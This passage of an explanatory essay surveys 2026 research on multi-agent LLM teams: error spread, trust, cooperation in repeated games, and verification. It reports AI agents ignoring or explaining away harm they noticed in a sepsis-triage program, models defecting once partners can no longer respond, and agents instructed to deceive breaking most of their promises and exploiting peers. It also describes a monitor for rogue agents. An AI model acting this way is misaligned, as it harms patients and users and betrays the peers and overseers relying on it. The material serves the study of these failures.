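A hierarchy can be more vulnerable than a flat team when communication between agents is faulty. In *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), such faults caused flat teams, whose members all talked to each other, to lose 37 to 62 per cent of the tasks they could otherwise complete, while chains and hierarchies lost about 97 per cent. This is probably because a supervisor can compare several answers only if they arrive intact. Switching to another model rescued at most 4.5 per cent of the failed tasks, while switching to a flat structure rescued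 19 to 27 per cent.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced how errors spread in 95 failed runs. Often, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, which acted on it. The error typically passed through five recorded steps before anything visibly went wrong. In 90 per cent of the runs from one system, Magentic-One, the agents had evidence against the error but never used it. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) reports that models make poor use of a peer's track record and rely too much on its current opinion, even when that opinion is wrong.

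In these cases a peer supplied bad work. A team can also fail when every member does its own part but leaves the overall result to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

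Teams caught fewer cases than single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, about 35 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An operator therefore cannot predict a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent or of the same team on another task.

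Another model labelled each transcript for whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. Teams tested less and noticed harm less often than single agents, and when they did notice it, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. On the sepsis task, these differences accounted for 84 per cent of the gap between teams and single agents. On the news task, the link was clear only for Opus 4.7. The labelling model had access to the outcome of each run, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to quote evidence for each one.

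Srinivasan and colleagues call this *diffusion of responsibility*. A coder who saw the plan failing often behaved as if the rest of the team would still make it work. But they did not measure what the agents expected of each other, and a coder who keeps to its assigned module may just be following instructions.

| Change to the team | Effect |
|---|---|
| Agents review each other's work, with or without a focus on safety | Not reliable |
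| A group chat | Partly helpful on the sepsis task for the two most capable models |
| A written safety specification from the manager | Modest and uneven |
| One coder responsible for the safety of the whole program and free to change any part | Helpful for most models |
| Both the specification and the responsible coder | Most reliable |

The responsible coder restored the rates of testing and repair. The specification left those rates unchanged and seems to have worked by making each agent more cautious. Combining the two remedies also worked best when teams wrote business proposals, with an ethics lead in place of the coder. All these teams ran on Claude models, so the remedies may work differently with other models.

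### A peer with nothing to lose

The threshold treats the chance of a deviation as fixed, but a peer that chooses its moves may deviate more often if it learns that nobody reacts.

Suppose two agents each earn 8 in a round when both cooperate and 5 when both defect. If only one defects, it earns 10 and the other earns nothing. If one agent treats every defection as a slip and keeps cooperating, its peer can earn 2 more per round by defecting. Suppose instead that each defection has a probability r of making the agent stop cooperating for good. The peer then risks losing 3 in each later round, so with N rounds left, it gains from defecting only if 2 > 3rN. With ten rounds left, a 7 per cent chance of losing the agent's cooperation is enough to deter the peer.

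An agent's response to a deviation is what can deter a peer, whatever the agent expects the peer to do next. An agent that follows a rule of returning every defection would return one even if it believed the defection was an accident. The problem arises when an agent changes neither its forecast nor its behaviour after a deviation. No response can deter a peer from errors it does not choose to make, but a model trained alongside peers that never react may learn that it benefits from deviating.

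Some language models defect once the other player can no longer respond. Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games for *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, and told them how many rounds each game would last. In ten-round games about cooperation, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the last. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57 per cent of last rounds.

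de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, found similar differences in a prisoner's dilemma of 20 rounds. When their partner had been generous, GPT-5.2 always defected in the last round and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated. Gemini 3 always cooperated if it had been told that the partner was cooperative by reputation, and otherwise only some of the time. A partner that knows which model it faces could use this to time its own defection.

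Agents may also be unable to respond to one peer without hurting the rest. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had four copies of a small model, Gemma 3 12B, share a resource that some of them had to give up earnings to maintain. When three agents were told to be benevolent and one to deceive, and they could exchange messages, the deceiver earned 7.13 per round and the others 1.38. Without messages, the deceiver earned 3.76 and the others 2.14. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, where the victim could simply stop cooperating, deceivers earned less against neutral agents than neutral agents earned with each other.

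### When agents trust too little

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had GPT-4 play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used above, against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in every later round. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again after the defection, and changes to the wording, the labels and the currency made little difference.

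Besides misplaced suspicion, GPT-4 may also have defected because it earned more that way. Against a partner that always cooperates, it earned 10 a round by defecting and would have earned 8 by cooperating. When the researchers told it the other player would defect once and then cooperate, it defected from start to finish. But when they told it the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it began to cooperate again. People also forgave more in the experiments where they knew a computer reversed some moves.

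Later models still rarely cooperate right after an opponent defects. In Affonso's games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 per cent after its opponent had defected. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 83.6 and 0.3 per cent of the time. Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" and compares them to grim trigger, a strategy that defects in every round after an opponent's first defection. These figures can't show whether the models were playing grim trigger, because tit-for-tat also defects right after a defection. Some of the opponents also defected in every round, so cooperating with them again would have been a mistake.

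In the study by de Melo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 91 per cent of the time with generous partners and 18 per cent with partners that exploited them. The models also cooperated more with partners described before the game as cooperative (62 per cent) than with those described as competitive (42 per cent), although the partners' strategies were the same.

Answering every defection with another lowers both agents' scores when some defections are accidents. Suppose two agents play tit-for-tat and each move has a 10 per cent chance of being reversed. The first reversal comes after about five rounds on average. The partner then defects in response, the first agent responds in kind, and the two take turns defecting until another accident restores cooperation or leads to mutual defection. In the long run, they spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the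 four possible combinations of moves and average 5.75 points per round. They would average 7.4 if both ignored the reversals.

Cooperation lasts much longer if agents retaliate only after two defections in a row. Two agents that did this would cooperate for about 56 rounds, on average, before accidental defections led either one to retaliate. But a peer that defected every other round would never trigger retaliation, and its average payoff would be 9 per round, more than the 8 it could earn by always cooperating.

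Tirapongprasert and colleagues observed such a spiral in a prisoner's dilemma with a 10 per cent reversal rate. In a game without messages, one agent defected in round 6 to test its partner. Each agent then responded to the other's previous move, so one returned to cooperation just as the other retaliated. By round 20 both had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate, and they defected until the game ended in round 30. An agent that treated every defection as an accident would have misread the deliberate test, but it would have avoided the collapse.

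Suspicion can also stop joint work altogether. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) describes a game in which four agents escape only if one of them submits a correct four-part password. An agent can pay a coin to check a teammate's part. The game eliminates any agent that submits a wrong password, or a random agent if nobody submits one. Three agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth was a program that made errors on a schedule.

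Once this teammate had proved reliable, four of the six models checked roughly 60 to 85 per cent less than copies that had no memory of earlier games. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly reduced its checking. In the games with errors, it made 5.6 checks per game and survived 44 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.1 made 1.9 checks and survived 84 per cent. Nearly all of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses came from rounds in which nobody submitted a password. The game penalises delay heavily, so the results are weak evidence about settings where delay carries no penalty.

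After an error, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly checked the teammate responsible, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 spread their checks over the whole team. Suspecting everyone makes sense if the others are copies of the agent that failed. Here only the scripted teammate had failed, so the extra checks on the others were mostly wasted.

The timing of errors mattered too. Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57 per cent of its checks at the teammate responsible after two errors in consecutive games, but only 24 per cent after two errors four games apart. Chen points out that an observer who simply counted errors would treat both cases the same. If an agent's errors tend to persist once they begin, two in a row may be a single episode, and two errors further apart would be more worrying because they are separate episodes.

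### Between trusting and stopping

An agent can reduce its trust by degrees. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) gives each peer a trust score T and updates it after each round:

new T = λT + (1 − λ)(ρV + (1 − ρ)A).

V is the result of a check on the peer's answer, A measures its consistency, ρ sets the balance between V and A, and λ sets how slowly the score changes. With λ at 0.8, a complete failure lowers a score of 0.9 to 0.72, and five perfect results bring it back to about 0.9. Other agents must treat a low-trust peer's opinions as objections to verify, not as evidence. If consistency means agreement with the rest of the team, though, errors that the models share will raise the score.

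Agents still have to turn a score into a sensible action. In Chu and Huang's scenarios, the best response to a partner's failure was sometimes a contract that paid for performance. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Sonnet 5 chose that contract even after a success, and after a failure they bought a more expensive guarantee. Giving models the exact probabilities helped little. With them, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes on those decisions but made three new ones.

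Trust in a peer can also fall before the peer does anything wrong. *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) describes a monitor that estimates a team's chance of success from how uncertain an agent is about its next action. If the agent seems confused, the monitor intervenes during the task. This method is better suited to agents that fail through confusion than to agents that confidently follow a different plan.

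After a deviation, an agent can ask its peer what it plans to do next. In a prisoner's dilemma study by Tirapongprasert and colleagues, a neutral agent's chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection rose from 9 to 22 per cent when agents could send messages. In one game, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17. One wrote that it hoped they could cooperate from then on, and both cooperated in the next round.

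The value of such a message depends on who sends it. Neutral agents broke about 1 per cent of their promises to cooperate, while agents instructed to deceive broke 84 per cent. If both kinds make the same promise, an observer can't tell them apart by the promise itself, but it can check whether they keep it. If the observer initially thinks a peer is equally likely to be neutral or deceptive, a single broken promise raises the chance that the peer is deceptive to about 88 per cent, even allowing for the one move in ten that is reversed by accident.

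An apology is a similar signal. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told two copies of a model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had ended, let each apologise, and then asked for their next moves. Mistral Large 3 apologised after the other player had exploited it, yet kept defecting even when its opponent cooperated. In another experiment, an agent could compensate its opponent by accepting a larger penalty to reduce the opponent's. After one player had defected on the other, apologies with compensation led to mutual cooperation when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro played a copy of itself, but not when Claude Opus 4.8 or Mistral Large 3 did. Even an apology with compensation is therefore weak evidence of what a model will do next, until the observer knows how that model behaves after apologising.

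Before an irreversible step, an agent should verify the facts instead of asking for reassurance. With L at 99 and a check that reduces the payoff by 0.5, checking is worthwhile once the risk of a deviation exceeds about 0.5 per cent, so the agent should check even a peer with a good record. *PCM* (2026) gives the example of an agent that asks another to refund $120 and claims that a named person approved it. The requesting agent may be lying, or it may have mistaken a failed step for a successful one. The proposed protocol therefore requires cryptographic evidence that some other party recorded the approval, because the requesting agent's own signature would prove only that it had made the claim.

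Checks work best when the checker knows what to look for. Huang and colleagues let agents challenge each other's work and added an inspector to correct messages. In one coding team, a faulty agent had cut the score from 76.2 to 43.3, and the two measures together brought it back to 75.0. Those tasks had clear right answers, but in *Aligning AI Teams* the harm came from how the whole program balanced safety against cost, and reviews did not reliably help.

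A fallback lets an agent stop relying on a peer without abandoning the task. The agent might use a slower method, give the work to a different model or return the system to its last safe state. A good fallback raises f, which justifies ending reliance on the peer at a lower risk. A fallback can also conceal failure, so anyone who receives a fallback answer needs to know where it came from. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 55 per cent of the failed Magentic-One runs ended with a fallback answer supplied by the software that ran the agents.

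A peer with a 19 per cent chance of deviating can still do work if the loss from a failure is less than about four times the gain from a success. This work lets the peer rebuild its record, but the record restores trust only for similar work. In one of Chu and Huang's scenarios, a software change affected a partner's performance on one kind of job, and the partner's results on another kind gave no information about the change.

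An agent's track record also applies only to the model version that produced it. In Affonso's games, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Mini 6 per cent. If an operator replaces an agent's model, the other agents should not trust the new model because of the old one's record.
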